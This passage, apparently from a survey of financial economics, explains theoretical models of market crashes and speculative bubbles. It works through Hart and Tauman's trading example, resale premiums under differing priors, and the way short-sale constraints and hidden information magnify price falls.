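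If a newspaper had reported before the first day that the state was not 9, neither trader would have learned anything about the company. But the market would have started from the second row of the day-by-day table and crashed on day 4 instead of day 5.

Hart and Tauman compare their example to a well-known puzzle with the same structure as the one about the messy diners. The diners could sit there for ever without the cook's announcement. The crash has no external shock in the sense that Alice and Bob need no such announcement to get started. Bob would have sold on the first day in one of the possible states, so his purchase rules that state out.

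The process still needs a starting date. If Alice and Bob had started trading on the same information a week earlier, the crash would have come a week earlier. So they must have either received their private information shortly before the first day or begun watching each other only then. An investigator would find no cause in the days just before the crash, and would have to look further back and be able to see what the traders knew to find where the process began.

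### How the nine states end

If Bob's block is {1, 2, 3, 4}, he therefore buys until Alice has sold four days in a row, and then sells. If it is {5, 6, 7, 8}, he buys until she has sold two days in a row, and then sells. If it is {9}, he sells at once.

Alice's plan mirrors his. With {7, 8, 9} she sells until Bob has bought once, and then buys. With {4, 5, 6} she waits until he has bought three times, and with {1, 2, 3} she never changes her mind. The calm lasts until one of them gives in:

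| True state | Bob gives in after | Alice gives in after | How the calm ends | Bad states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 4 days | never | both sell on day 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 days | 3 days | both buy on day 4 | none |
| 5 or 6 | 2 days | 3 days | both sell on day 3 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 2 days | 1 day | both buy on day 2 | none |
| 9 | at once | 1 day | both sell on day 1 | 9 |

Six of the nine states end in a crash, but only three of those six are bad. In states 2 and 3 both traders sell, but the fall in earnings they feared does not happen, much as no recession followed the crash of October 1987. Neither trader has made a mistake, because even with their information pooled, Alice and Bob could not tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart, and a one-in-three chance of bad earnings is enough to make them sell.

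After a longer calm, a crash is also weaker evidence that the company is in trouble. If both traders sell on day 1, the company is certainly in trouble. The chance falls to 1/2 if they first both sell on day 3, and to 1/3 if they do so on day 5.

Hart and Tauman call the opposite outcome, in which both traders want to buy, a "bubble". The buyers here are always right, since none of states 4, 7 and 8 is bad, although the word usually suggests that people are paying too much. Both traders buy only after Alice becomes certain that the earnings will hold up.

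The crash would surprise an outsider more than it would surprise the traders. In state 1, Alice knows that Bob's block is {1, 2, 3, 4}, so on the first day she can work out everything that will follow. Hart and Tauman point this out and suggest state 5 instead. In state 5, Alice cannot tell whether the calm will end with selling on day 3 or buying on day 4, and Bob cannot tell whether it will end with selling on day 3 or buying on day 2, but both know on the first day that the calm will end within the week. They cannot act on this knowledge because the trading rule depends only on the day's probability of the bad event, not on what the other trader is about to do.

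### A longer calm goes with a smaller disagreement

In a larger example, the calm before the crash lasts longer. Hart and Tauman credit this family of examples to Aumann. There are sixteen equally likely states, of which 1, 6, 11 and 16 are bad. Alice's partition is {1 to 4}, {5 to 8}, {9 to 12}, {13 to 16}, and Bob's is {1 to 5}, {6 to 10}, {11 to 15}, {16}. If the true state is 1, Alice's posterior probability of a bad state is 1/4 and Bob's is 1/5, so with a cutoff of 0.22 she sells and he buys.

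| Day | States not yet ruled out | Alice's posterior | Bob's posterior | What the day's orders rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 16, where Bob would have sold |
| 2 | 1 to 15 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 13 to 15, where Alice would have bought |
| 3 | 1 to 12 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 11 and 12, where Bob would have sold |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 9 and 10, where Alice would have bought |
| 5 | 1 to 8 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 6 to 8, where Bob would have sold |
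| 6 | 1 to 5 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 5, where Alice would have bought |
| 7 | 1 to 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | nothing, and both sell |

The crash comes on day 7, after six quiet days. If the true state is 6 instead, the crash comes on day 5, after four quiet days, as in the smaller example. This time, however, neither trader can be sure of it in advance. False alarms are also more common. Ten of the sixteen states end in a crash, and only four of those ten are bad.

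For any whole number *n* of at least 1, there is an example with (*n* + 1)² states. Alice has *n* + 1 blocks of *n* + 1 states each. Bob has *n* blocks of *n* + 2 states each, and one block with a single state. Every block contains exactly one bad state. If the true state is 1, there are 2*n* quiet days, and the crash comes on day 2*n* + 1. The initial gap between the two posteriors is

1/(*n* + 1) − 1/(*n* + 2) = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

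No example with this many blocks can have a longer run of quiet days. If a quiet day ruled nothing out, Alice would sell and Bob would buy in every remaining state. Her posteriors, averaged over those states, would then be at or above the cutoff, and his would be below it. But with a common prior, both averages equal the probability of the bad event given the remaining states, so they cannot differ. Every quiet day must therefore eliminate at least one whole block. The traders start with 2*n* + 2 blocks between them and each must keep at least one, so there can be at most 2*n* quiet days.

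The gap shrinks quickly as the calm gets longer. Hart and Tauman's model has no price. They suggest imagining a fixed price and a fixed quantity, which need not change while one trader sells and the other buys. Once both want to sell, the price would presumably fall, but the model does not determine how far. The last column of the next table gives a rough estimate, assuming that the share is worth $100 if earnings hold up and nothing if they fall. It shows how much less Bob thinks the share is worth after the crash than before it.

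| *n* | States | Quiet days | Alice's posterior | Bob's posterior | Gap | Fall in Bob's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 11% |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 6% |
| 10 | 121 | 20 | 1/11 | 1/12 | 1/132 | 0.8% |
| 125 | 15,876 | 250 | 1/126 | 1/127 | 1/16,002 | 0.006% |

With nine states, Bob's valuation falls from $75 to about $67. With 250 quiet days, roughly a year of trading, it falls by less than a cent. These falls are upper limits, since a drop in earnings rarely makes a share worthless. So in this family of examples, Bob can completely reverse his orders after a long calm even though his opinion has barely changed. A large fall in prices would require something else, such as other buyers disappearing at the same time.

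Examples with unequal probabilities can do better. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) describe conversations with an "expert", someone whose opinion would stay the same even if both people pooled everything they knew. Alice is such an expert when the true state is 1. In one of their examples, the expert keeps saying 3/4, while the other person says 1/4 twice and then 3/4.

Suppose these two people trade instead of talking, and each sells when the probability of the bad event is at least 1/2. By the same reasoning as before, there are four quiet days and a crash on the fifth, but this time the buyer's valuation drops from $75 to $25. By the traders' own prior, the chance of such a crash after four quiet days is only about 1%, compared with one in three in the nine-state example.

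A general theorem suggests that large disagreements should be short-lived. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. An order to buy or sell is one bit. The result does not apply directly to Alice and Bob, who follow a fixed rule and are not trying to inform each other, so they may take longer to agree. Still, it suggests that perfectly rational traders who share a prior should rarely disagree widely for months and then suddenly agree.

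### How robust is the example?

Hart and Tauman say that one could change almost any feature of their nine-state example, including the probabilities, the number of traders, their rules and the prices, without significantly affecting the result. This is true of small changes, but some larger ones affect it a great deal.

The delay before the crash depends on the traders seeing each other's orders rather than hearing each other's probabilities. Suppose state 5 is 2% more likely than the ordinary states and state 9 is 4% more likely. Alice's posterior is then about 0.333 with her first block, 0.338 with her second and 0.342 with her third. If she announced this number, Bob would immediately know her block and want to sell. He learns nothing from seeing only that she is selling, so the crash still happens on day 5.

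Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that when people announce numbers, a single step is enough to reach agreement for almost any choice of probabilities. People will therefore keep announcing the same numbers for a long time only if the probabilities happen to line up exactly. A long run of identical orders doesn't require this coincidence, because traders with slightly different estimates can place the same order.

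The same point makes it harder to add realistic detail. If the size of Alice's order depended on how pessimistic she was, Bob could work out her block from the size of her first sale. Hart and Tauman say that the model can include prices, limit orders and varying quantities as long as the traders' policies reveal the same information, which is a demanding condition. But traders in a real market see each other's orders mixed in with many others, so they might find it hard to infer anything so precise.

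A longer calm also requires more exact numbers. In the nine-state example, any cutoff above 1/4 and no higher than 1/3 works. In the example with 250 quiet days, the cutoff must lie between about 0.787% and 0.794%. If state 1 were 1% likelier than the other states, Bob would sell on the first day and there would be no calm.

#### Different priors

Hart and Tauman write that they assume a common prior only for simplicity and that it plays no role in the example. They are right that Alice and Bob can start from slightly different priors, because the example depends only on whether each posterior is above or below 0.3.

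A moderate difference in priors, however, prevents the crash. Suppose Bob thinks state 1 is only four-fifths as likely as each of the other states, while Alice still thinks all nine are equally likely. The first four days go as before. On day 5 Bob again rules out state 4, but his posterior is 0.8/2.8, or 2/7, which is below 0.3, so he keeps buying. Alice keeps selling, and neither can learn anything more from the other. They can keep trading forever, even though it is common knowledge what each will do, because Aumann's theorem does not apply to people with different priors. The crash in Hart and Tauman's model happens when the traders stop disagreeing, so their priors must be close enough for that to happen.

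An outsider could not tell these two markets apart during the first four days, since Alice selling and Bob buying could precede either a crash or an endless calm. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) offers a criterion for concluding from the record of a dialogue alone that two people do not share a common prior. But the criterion uses the probabilities that people state, and a record of orders contains much less information.

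#### Different cutoffs

Hart and Tauman also say that it does not matter whether the traders follow the same rule. But suppose Bob sells only when his posterior reaches 0.4, perhaps because he is less worried about risk than Alice. On day 5 both posteriors are 1/3, so Alice sells and Bob buys, and this continues forever. They now hold the same belief about the company and trade only because they act on it differently.

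Mathews and Bagchi (2019) made this point in *Conflict without an Apparent Cause*, which applies the mechanism to war. In their model, two adversaries decide in each period whether to attack or wait, and an adversary that waits reveals something about what it knows. In their simplest example, one side knows which half of the possible states contains the true one, and the other side knows nothing. If the informed side has good prospects, it attacks at once. If it waits, its rival infers that the informed side's prospects are poor and attacks in the next period, although nothing outside has changed.

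In a larger example, the first side attacks after five quiet periods if the true state is in one range, and the second side attacks after two if it is in another. In a third range, both sides put the chance that conditions favour the second side at 1/2. Neither ever attacks there, because the first side would attack only if that chance were at most 3/10, and the second only if it were at least 3/4. Mathews and Bagchi observe that this cannot happen in Hart and Tauman's model, where both traders have the same cutoff and must end up on the same side of it.

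#### More traders, and rules of thumb

Hart and Tauman suggest that the simplest way to add traders is to have many who know what Alice knows and many who know what Bob knows. This makes the market larger without adding information. The model also needs some traders of other kinds, because if Alice and Bob had to trade with each other, a filled order would reveal too much about the other side.

Hart and Tauman think their traders behave much like some real ones. A trader may buy every day but plan to start selling if others keep selling for long enough, because so many sellers may know something. Some technical analysis (trading on patterns in past market data) works this way. Bob's plan to sell after Alice has sold for four days is a rule of this kind, and the model shows that following such a rule can be rational.

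But the right number of days depends on what Bob knows. It is four with one block, two with another and none with the third. A trader without Bob's private information would have no reason to copy the four-day rule. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that persistent selling is a warning, but it doesn't support any particular rule for when to act on it.

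## The third view: people trade because they read the same news differently

In Hart and Tauman's model, a crash requires traders to stop disagreeing, and they may never do so if their priors differ enough. Economists who hold the third view start from this lasting disagreement. In most of their models, everyone sees the same public information and knows what everyone else believes. Traders therefore learn nothing from an order to sell, since they already knew the seller's opinion.

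Most of these models also assume a short-sale constraint and risk-neutral traders, who care only about average payoffs. The most optimistic traders then own all the shares and set the price, an idea Werner traces to a 1977 article by the economist Edward Miller.

### A stock that keeps changing owners

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, asked what happens when investors can also look forward to selling. In their example, a stock pays a dividend of either 0 or 1 each period, and money one period away is worth 0.75 times as much as money now. There are two large groups of investors, represented here by Ruth and Omar. Both think that the chance of a dividend depends only on whether the stock paid one last time, but they disagree about the probabilities:

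| Last dividend | Ruth: next is 0 | Ruth: next is 1 | Omar: next is 0 | Omar: next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Omar expects dividends to come in runs, while Ruth thinks a dividend is more likely after a period without one. Each is certain of their own probabilities, and no record of past dividends will change their minds.

Ruth's hold-forever values, *V*(0) after no dividend and *V*(1) after a dividend, satisfy

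*V*(0) = 0.75 × [1/2 × *V*(0) + 1/2 × (1 + *V*(1))]

*V*(1) = 0.75 × [2/3 × *V*(0) + 1/3 × (1 + *V*(1))].

For Ruth, the solution is *V*(0) = 4/3 and *V*(1) = 11/9. With Omar's probabilities, the same equations give 16/11 and 21/11. Omar values the dividends more than Ruth in both states, so one might expect him to own the stock all the time, at a price of 1.45 after no dividend and 1.91 after a dividend.

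But at those prices Ruth would want to buy. After a period without a dividend, she could pay 1.45, wait for the next dividend, collect it and sell to Omar for 1.91. She thinks this plan is worth 1.75, so the price after no dividend must be at least 1.75. Omar can now do the same in reverse. If he buys after a dividend and sells to Ruth at 1.75 the first time the stock fails to pay, his plan is worth 2.03 to him. That raises what Ruth will pay, which raises what Omar will pay, by smaller and smaller amounts. The prices settle where

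*p*(0) = 0.75 × [1/2 × *p*(0) + 1/2 × (1 + *p*(1))], using Ruth's probabilities, and

*p*(1) = 0.75 × [1/4 × *p*(0) + 3/4 × (1 + *p*(1))], using Omar's.

| Last dividend | Ruth's hold-forever value | Omar's hold-forever value | Price | Owner | Resale premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/3 = 1.33 | 16/11 = 1.45 | 24/13 = 1.85 | Ruth | 0.39 |
| 1 | 11/9 = 1.22 | 21/11 = 1.91 | 27/13 = 2.08 | Omar | 0.17 |

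After a period without a dividend, Ruth pays 1.85 for a stock whose dividends she values at only 1.33, because she expects an event that Omar will treat as a sign of good times. In either state, the person who doesn't own the stock would pay only 22/13, or 1.69, for it and would sell it short if possible.

Tirole's argument rules out such a premium when traders share a common prior, because one can then add up everyone's expected gains using a single set of probabilities. Ruth and Omar use different probabilities, so each can expect to break even on every purchase by selling to the other. The premium remains even when traders know the last date. Suppose only two more dividends are due and the most recent one was 0. Ruth's hold-forever value is 0.61, but she will pay 0.73 because, if the next dividend is 1, she can sell Omar the claim to the final dividend for 0.56, and she values that claim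 at only 0.25. The premium disappears only when one dividend remains, because nobody can resell then.

Harrison and Kreps thought a similar premium would survive some short selling, though it would be harder to see. They also admitted to making a "heroic" assumption, which in this example is that Ruth and Omar agree exactly on what the price will be in each possible future, even though they disagree about how likely each one is.

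### When the most optimistic trader keeps changing

Werner proves a general theorem about when a resale premium arises. Suppose the traders are risk-neutral, discount the future by the same factor β and cannot sell short. The price today is then the highest value that any trader places on owning the asset for one period:

*p*ₜ = the largest, over all traders *i*, of β × *E*ᵢ[*p*ₜ₊₁ + *d*ₜ₊₁],

where *d* is the dividend and *E*ᵢ is an average taken with trader *i*'s probabilities. The price can never be below anyone's hold-forever value *V*ᵢ, since any trader could buy the asset and keep it. Werner says that beliefs exhibit "valuation switching" if no single trader has the highest hold-forever value in every possible future. The theorem states that if beliefs exhibit valuation switching, the price is strictly above everyone's hold-forever value.

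To prove it, suppose that the price today equals some trader *i*'s hold-forever value. Then

*p*ₜ ≥ β × *E*ᵢ[*p*ₜ₊₁ + *d*ₜ₊₁] ≥ β × *E*ᵢ[*V*ᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + *d*ₜ₊₁] = *V*ᵢ,ₜ = *p*ₜ.

The two ends are equal, so everything in between is equal too. Trader *i* gives every possible event positive probability, so the price must equal *i*'s hold-forever value in every event that could come next. Repeating the step extends this to every later event. But with valuation switching, some trader *j* has a higher hold-forever value than *i* in one of those events. The price there would be below *j*'s value, which is impossible.

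Switching is enough to produce a premium, but a premium can also arise without it. In Harrison and Kreps's example, Omar always has the higher hold-forever value, and the premium arises because Ruth is sometimes more optimistic about the next period alone.

The proof also shows that if there is a premium in any possible future, there must be one today, because an investor who foresees even a small chance of a bubble next year will pay extra for the asset now. In these models, a premium can grow or disappear after an asset starts trading, but it cannot appear where there was none before.

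One weakness of Harrison and Kreps's example is that its traders never learn. If a dividend follows about half of a hundred periods without one, Omar ought to begin doubting his figure of one third. Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, let the traders learn. His asset pays $1 each period with a fixed but unknown probability, and pays nothing otherwise. Ruth starts by treating all values of that probability as equally likely. Omar uses a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended for cases of ignorance, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. After *s* dividends in *t* periods, they estimate the chance of another as

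Ruth: (*s* + 1)/(*t* + 2)  Omar: (*s* + 1/2)/(*t* + 1).

Before any dividends, both estimates are 1/2. Omar's estimate then follows the record more closely. After three dividends in four periods, his is 0.70 and Ruth's is 0.67. After one in four, his is 0.30 and hers is 0.33. So Omar is more optimistic when the stock has paid in more than half of the periods, and Ruth is when it has paid in fewer than half. A long enough run of good or bad luck can change who is more optimistic, no matter how long the record is, so by Werner's theorem there is always a premium.

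With an interest rate of 5%, the asset is initially worth $10 to both Ruth and Omar if they have to keep it. Morris calculated that the price would be about 8% higher, or $10.80, even though the two agree on the asset's value on the first day and only expect to disagree later.

The premium disappears only if one trader stays the most optimistic after every possible dividend record. A trader who starts out clearly more optimistic may not stay that way. In one of Morris's examples, one trader thinks the chance of a dividend is either 1/5 or 4/5, and another thinks it is either 1/5 or 3/5. Each initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. After three dividends in six periods, the first trader's estimate is 0.500 and the second's is 0.509. This record fits 1/5 and 4/5 equally well, but it fits 3/5 much better than 1/5, so the second trader now thinks 3/5 is more likely.

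Learning shrinks the premium over time. After 100 periods, Ruth's and Omar's estimates can differ by at most half a percentage point, and the price converges to the asset's true value as the record grows. Morris's model therefore suits new assets better than old ones.

### Reading one signal in two ways

Varian (1989), in *Differences of Opinion in Financial Markets*, and Harris and Raviv attribute disagreement to traders interpreting the same news differently. In the version of Harris and Raviv's model that Werner presents, an asset will make a single high or low payment, and the traders agree on the prior chance of each. Before the payment, they see a series of public signals, each positive or negative. Each trader has two numbers, *a* and *b*, with 0 < *b* < *a* < 1. The trader thinks that a positive signal of size *y* has a probability density proportional to *a*ʸ if the payment will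 be high and to *b*ʸ if it will be low. For negative signals, the two are swapped.

Each unit of signal therefore multiplies the trader's odds of a high payment by *a*/*b*. If *m* is the sum of all the signals so far, the trader's posterior for a high payment is

1 / (1 + (prior chance of low / prior chance of high) × (*b*/*a*)ᵐ).

A smaller ratio *b*/*a* means a stronger reaction to the signal. Suppose a high payment is $100, a low one is nothing, and the two are equally likely before any signal arrives. Each unit of signal doubles the odds Ruth gives to a high payment, because her ratio is 0.5, but multiplies Omar's odds by only 1.25, because his is 0.8.

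| Sum of signals | Ruth's posterior | Omar's posterior | Higher of the two valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.89 | 0.66 | $89 (Ruth) |
| +2 | 0.80 | 0.61 | $80 (Ruth) |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $50 (both) |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | $39 (Omar) |
| −3 | 0.11 | 0.34 | $34 (Omar) |

These readings do not meet Milgrom and Stokey's condition for public news to cause no trade, because Ruth and Omar disagree about how much more likely a signal is in one case than in the other. Still, they do not trade after every signal. If the sum rises from +2 to +3, the price goes up but Ruth keeps the asset. She sells to Omar only when the sum falls below zero.

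In Harris and Raviv's model, larger price changes come with heavier trading, busy days tend to follow busy days, and price changes tend to reverse. Harris and Raviv left out the resale premium by assuming, as in the last column, that the price equals the highest value any trader would put on the asset if they had to hold it forever.

Competitive prices would also include a premium. Suppose for simplicity that the sum is now zero and only one more signal is due, either +2 or −2. Ruth and Omar both think the asset is worth $50 and that the two signals are equally likely. After +2 the owner can sell to Ruth for $80, and after −2 the owner can sell to Omar for $39. The asset is therefore worth (80 + 39)/2, or $59.50, to either of them today. The extra $9.50 is the resale premium, and it comes entirely from the expectation that they will read the coming announcement differently.

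Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, attribute differing interpretations to overconfidence, a well-documented human failing. In their model, all investors see the same two streams of signals, but each of two groups overestimates the accuracy of a different stream. Each group knows exactly how far its forecast is from the other's and believes the other group is mistaken.

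If trading costs nothing, they trade whenever the two forecasts cross. An owner then sells at no visible profit, since the buyer's forecast is only just higher, but the right to resell is still valuable. Suppose owners wait until the other group's forecast is higher by some small amount, which earns them a gain *G* on each sale, and let *D* be the value today of a dollar received at the next sale. The buyer gets the same right to resell, so today's price includes the gains from every later sale:

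*G* × (*D* + *D*² + *D*³ + ...) = *G* × *D*/(1 − *D*).

Waiting for a smaller gap reduces *G* but makes sales more frequent, which brings *D* closer to 1. For example, a gain of $1 with *D* = 0.9 gives a total of $9, and a gain of 1 cent with *D* = 0.999 gives $9.99. As the gap shrinks to zero, the number of trades grows without limit while the premium stays substantial.

A tax on trading would reduce the number of trades much more than the premium, because owners would wait for larger disagreements before selling and earn more on each sale. In Scheinkman and Xiong's calibration, a tax of a little over 1% shrinks the premium by only about 10%.

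### Can reasonable people have different priors?

Scheinkman and Xiong's investors could discover their mistake by checking how accurate each stream of signals has been, but they never do. Harrison and Kreps make the stronger claim that people with the same substantive information may reasonably form different opinions. On their view, a stock has no objective value apart from the one the market forms from these opinions.

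Morris defends this position against three common objections. The first is that a theory with different priors can explain anything. He replies that economists freely assume different tastes and different private information, which also let a theory explain more. He adds that his own model makes definite predictions: there is a premium unless one trader is always the most optimistic, and it fades as people learn. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the idea that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

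Another objection is that rational people can disagree only if they have different information. Morris answers with the case of the new asset. Ruth's prior and Omar's are both standard ways to represent ignorance, and neither statisticians nor philosophers have agreed on which is right. Ruth would treat Omar's prior as information only if she thought he knew something about how often assets of this kind turn out well. If the asset is genuinely new, there may be no such knowledge to have. In an essay of the same year, *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris also asks why economists treat tastes as personal but not probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person.

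The third objection is that experience should have removed any differences in priors by now. Morris agrees that this happens where people have had time to learn, so he predicts that overpricing will be worst for assets with the shortest records. He cites evidence that the overpricing of newly listed companies falls from 34% for firms less than a year old to 4% for firms over twenty years old.

Wu and Guo (2003) argue in *Speculative trading with rational beliefs and endogenous uncertainty* that if the economy itself keeps changing, several different beliefs can all fit the data, so people may still disagree even after seeing a long record.

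The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Common Priors* (2001) that two people must have the same prior if they believe they were just as likely to have ended up with each other's. Suppose Ruth has her prior only because of the textbook she happened to study, and she thinks she could as easily have studied Omar's textbook. She then has no grounds for preferring her prior to Omar's. To keep disagreeing with him, she must believe that her prior has a better origin than his.

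Hanson's condition concerns what traders believe about their own priors, so it doesn't show that actual investors agree. Overconfident investors think that their own judgement has a better origin. But the condition weakens Morris's example, in which both priors are supposed to be equally sensible. It is hard to see how Ruth can admit that Omar's prior is as good as hers and still bet against him.

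Morris's case is also weakest for the most puzzling crashes. In October 1987 the share prices of long-established companies fell together, and investors had decades of data on those companies. Different priors could explain that fall only if something about the market was new, the economy was changing in the way Wu and Guo describe, or investors were overconfident.

### What makes the price fall

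Disagreement raises the price in these models and makes the asset change hands, but it doesn't necessarily make the price less stable. When the stock in Harrison and Kreps's example fails to pay a dividend, Omar sells everything to Ruth and the price falls from 27/13 to 24/13, or by 11%. If everyone shared Omar's beliefs, the price would fall by 24%. The fall is smaller with Ruth in the market because she is willing to buy after a missed dividend.

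Werner gives a similar example with a discount factor of 0.9. One trader puts the chance that the dividend will change next period at 3/4, and the other puts it at 1/4. Every share changes hands each time the dividend changes, but the price stays at 6.75. Neither trader ever thinks a share is worth more than 4.91 if held forever. In *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability* (2023), Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang also find that speculating on future disagreement dampens price swings in a model with private information.

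Bad public news can still cause a large fall. If the last announcement in the Harris and Raviv example is −2, the price drops 34%, from $59.50 to $39, while Omar's own valuation drops only 22%, from $50 to $39. The price falls further because it had included a premium for a disagreement that has now taken place.

The premium can disappear without any news about the asset's value. If the company cancels the announcement, Ruth and Omar still think the asset is worth $50, but they no longer expect to disagree, so the price falls from $59.50 to $50. Scheinkman and Xiong mention other ways for a premium to vanish, such as investors losing their overconfidence or public information becoming too precise to disagree about. They model a change of mind as an event that happens at a random time, and they don't explain what causes it. If investors know this may happen, the premium is smaller from the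 start.

An approaching final payment also removes the premium, as Werner points out, but this need not look like a crash. Suppose the announcement carries no information, so the chance of the $100 payment stays at one half either way. The asset is then worth $50 on average, but Ruth pays $80 for it after +2 and Omar pays $39 after −2. The final owner therefore loses $9.50 on average, which equals the premium. No owner expects this loss, and across many such assets it would show up as poor returns rather than a sudden fall in price.

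More shares coming to market can cause a much sharper drop. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, studied newly listed companies whose insiders may not sell for the first six months or so. The investors in their model are risk-averse and want a larger discount to hold more shares. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $60, pessimists think it is worth $40, and either group would want a $10 discount to hold all the shares on sale. The optimists buy them all at $50, and the pessimists stay out. If four times as many shares are on sale, the optimists would want a $40 discount to hold them all. The pessimists now buy too, and the price falls to $30. That is the average opinion of $50 less a $20 discount, which is half of $40 because the two groups share the risk.

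The resale premium shrinks as well. Owners gain from reselling to optimists only if opinions later differ by more than the discount for holding all the shares, which has risen from $10 to $40. In one of Hong and colleagues' calibrations, a fourfold increase in tradeable shares lowers the price by 76%, and the fraction of the stock that changes hands falls by 55%. But they assume that disagreement accounts for 80% of the initial price, so the calibration shows that new supply can eliminate almost all of a large premium, but not that the premium was that large.

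Hong and colleagues explain why the price often falls on the day insiders become free to sell, even though everyone knows that date in advance. Each group of overconfident investors expects the insiders to share its opinion. When the insiders turn out to be less optimistic than the current owners, they sell more than the owners expected.

This is the closest these models come to Hart and Tauman's, since the price falls when investors see what other people do. But the investors here were wrong about the insiders, while Alice and Bob reason correctly throughout. The fall also requires new sellers to enter the market on a particular date. If no dividend, announcement, deadline or new supply arrives, and nobody spontaneously changes their mind, Ruth and Omar have no reason to revise their opinions, however long they watch each other.

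Harrison and Kreps recognized that their model left out private information and uncertainty about how others would react to news. If investors faced both, they wrote, they would have to study prices and trading volume to find out what other people knew. They suggested that this might lead to a "legitimate" theory of technical analysis. Hart and Tauman's traders behave much as Harrison and Kreps imagined.

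## The fourth view: disagreement causes a crash only when something hides it or magnifies it

Hart and Tauman's model has no price, and in models of lasting disagreement a large fall in price usually needs an outside event to set it off. Other economists have looked for ways a small event could set off a large fall. In most of their models, something hidden has built up beforehand, such as bad news that nobody has acted on.

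### Pessimists who stay out of the market

In Hong and Stein's model, a short-sale constraint hides the bad news. Their paper *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes* was published in 2003 as *Differences of Opinion, Short-Sales Constraints and Market Crashes*. The model has two groups of investors, and each group receives its own signal about a share and ignores the other's. Neither group can sell short, but the model also includes rational arbitrageurs who can. The arbitrageurs know that both signals are informative, and they trade until the price equals their best estimate of the share's value.

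In a small example, a share is worth the average of two signals, one seen by Ruth and one by Omar. Ruth's signal is $100 and, for simplicity, everyone knows it. Omar's is $60, $50 or $10 with equal chances, and only he knows which. The arbitrageurs expect his signal to be $40, so the price is (100 + 40)/2, or $70. Omar thinks the share is worth less than that whichever signal he has. Since he cannot sell short, he stays out of the market, and the arbitrageurs learn nothing about his signal from his absence.

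Ruth then receives bad news, and her signal drops to $40. If the arbitrageurs could learn nothing more about Omar, the price would fall to $40. But as the price falls, they can watch for him to start buying. If his signal is $60, he buys as soon as the price is below $60, and the arbitrageurs learn his signal and set the price at (40 + 60)/2, or $50. If he does not buy at that point, his signal must be $50 or $10. If he still does not buy below $50, it must be $10.

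| Omar's signal | Price before | Price after Ruth's bad news | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $70 | $50 | $20 |
| $50 | $70 | $45 | $25 |
| $10 | $70 | $25 | $45 |

In the last row, Ruth's news accounts for $30 of the fall. The other $15 comes from bad news that Omar had all along, which the arbitrageurs discover only because he doesn't buy.

Good news has no such effect. If Ruth's signal had risen by $60 instead, the price would have gone up by $30 whatever Omar knew, because he would have stayed out of the market. The largest price changes are therefore falls, a pattern statisticians call negative skewness.

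Without the short-sale constraint, Omar would have sold short at the start if his signal were $10, and the size of his sale would have revealed that signal. The price would have begun at $55 and fallen by $30 on Ruth's news, as much as it would have risen on equally good news. The constraint delays some bad news until a day when the price is already falling. It does not make the share too expensive on average, since the prices that would fully reflect Omar's three possible signals are $80, $75 and $55, which average $70, so the fall is not the collapse of a resale premium.

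Hong and Stein use the same idea to explain why stocks move together more closely in a falling market. If the pessimists' hidden information concerns a whole industry, then when it comes out through one company's shares, the other companies' shares fall too. They also predict that negative skewness will be strongest after heavy trading. Heavy trading suggests strong disagreement, and the further apart opinions are, the more likely pessimists are to be staying out of the market with information others haven't seen.

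The arbitrageurs reason much as Bob does when he learns from Alice's failure to buy, but they need sufficiently bad news from Ruth to start. If her signal had fallen only to $80, the price would have dropped to $60, and the arbitrageurs would still have learned nothing about Omar. A small piece of news can reveal the hidden information only if some of the pessimists would buy at a price just below the current one.

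### Traders who do not know how much the others know

In *Rational Asset-Price Movements without News*, Romer (1993) assumes that everyone is rational but hides something different, the quality of other people's information. Some traders in his model know that their own information is neither the best nor the worst available, but not whether the rest of the market is better or worse informed.

Traders cannot work out from a single price both what the others believe and how sure they are. Suppose the other traders hold 20 shares at a price of $80. If they are well informed, they are confident and buy ten shares for every dollar the price is below their estimate, so they must think the share is worth $82. If they are poorly informed, they are cautious and buy only one share per dollar, so their estimate must be $100. Ruth's evidence points to $100. She would keep that figure if the others knew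 less than she does and switch to $82 if they knew more. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her estimate is the average, $91.

Now a few more shares come up for sale, for a reason that everyone knows has nothing to do with the company, and the price falls by a dollar. Ruth knows how many extra shares there were and how many she bought, so she can work out how many the others took. If they took ten, they are well informed, so Ruth cuts her estimate from $91 to $82 and wants to sell, even though the extra shares coming up for sale contained no news about the company.

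Everyone must know how many extra shares there are, because otherwise Ruth could not tell confident buyers from cautious ones. The event could also have pushed her estimate up to $100, so this mechanism does not make crashes more likely than sudden rises. Romer had to solve the model by computer simulation because traders' demand does not change in a straight line with the price.

His other model relies on small trading costs. An informed trader can pay a fee to trade at once, or save the fee and trade at a random later time, if at all. Old information therefore reaches the price on days when nothing has happened. Romer suggests that this kind of analysis may offer a rational explanation of the October 1987 crash.

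In a 1998 model by the economist In Ho Lee, trading costs let much more information build up. Traders choose when to trade but must pay a one-time fee to open an account. As the market becomes more certain about an asset, a weak signal changes its estimated value less, until the gain from trading on that signal no longer covers the fee.

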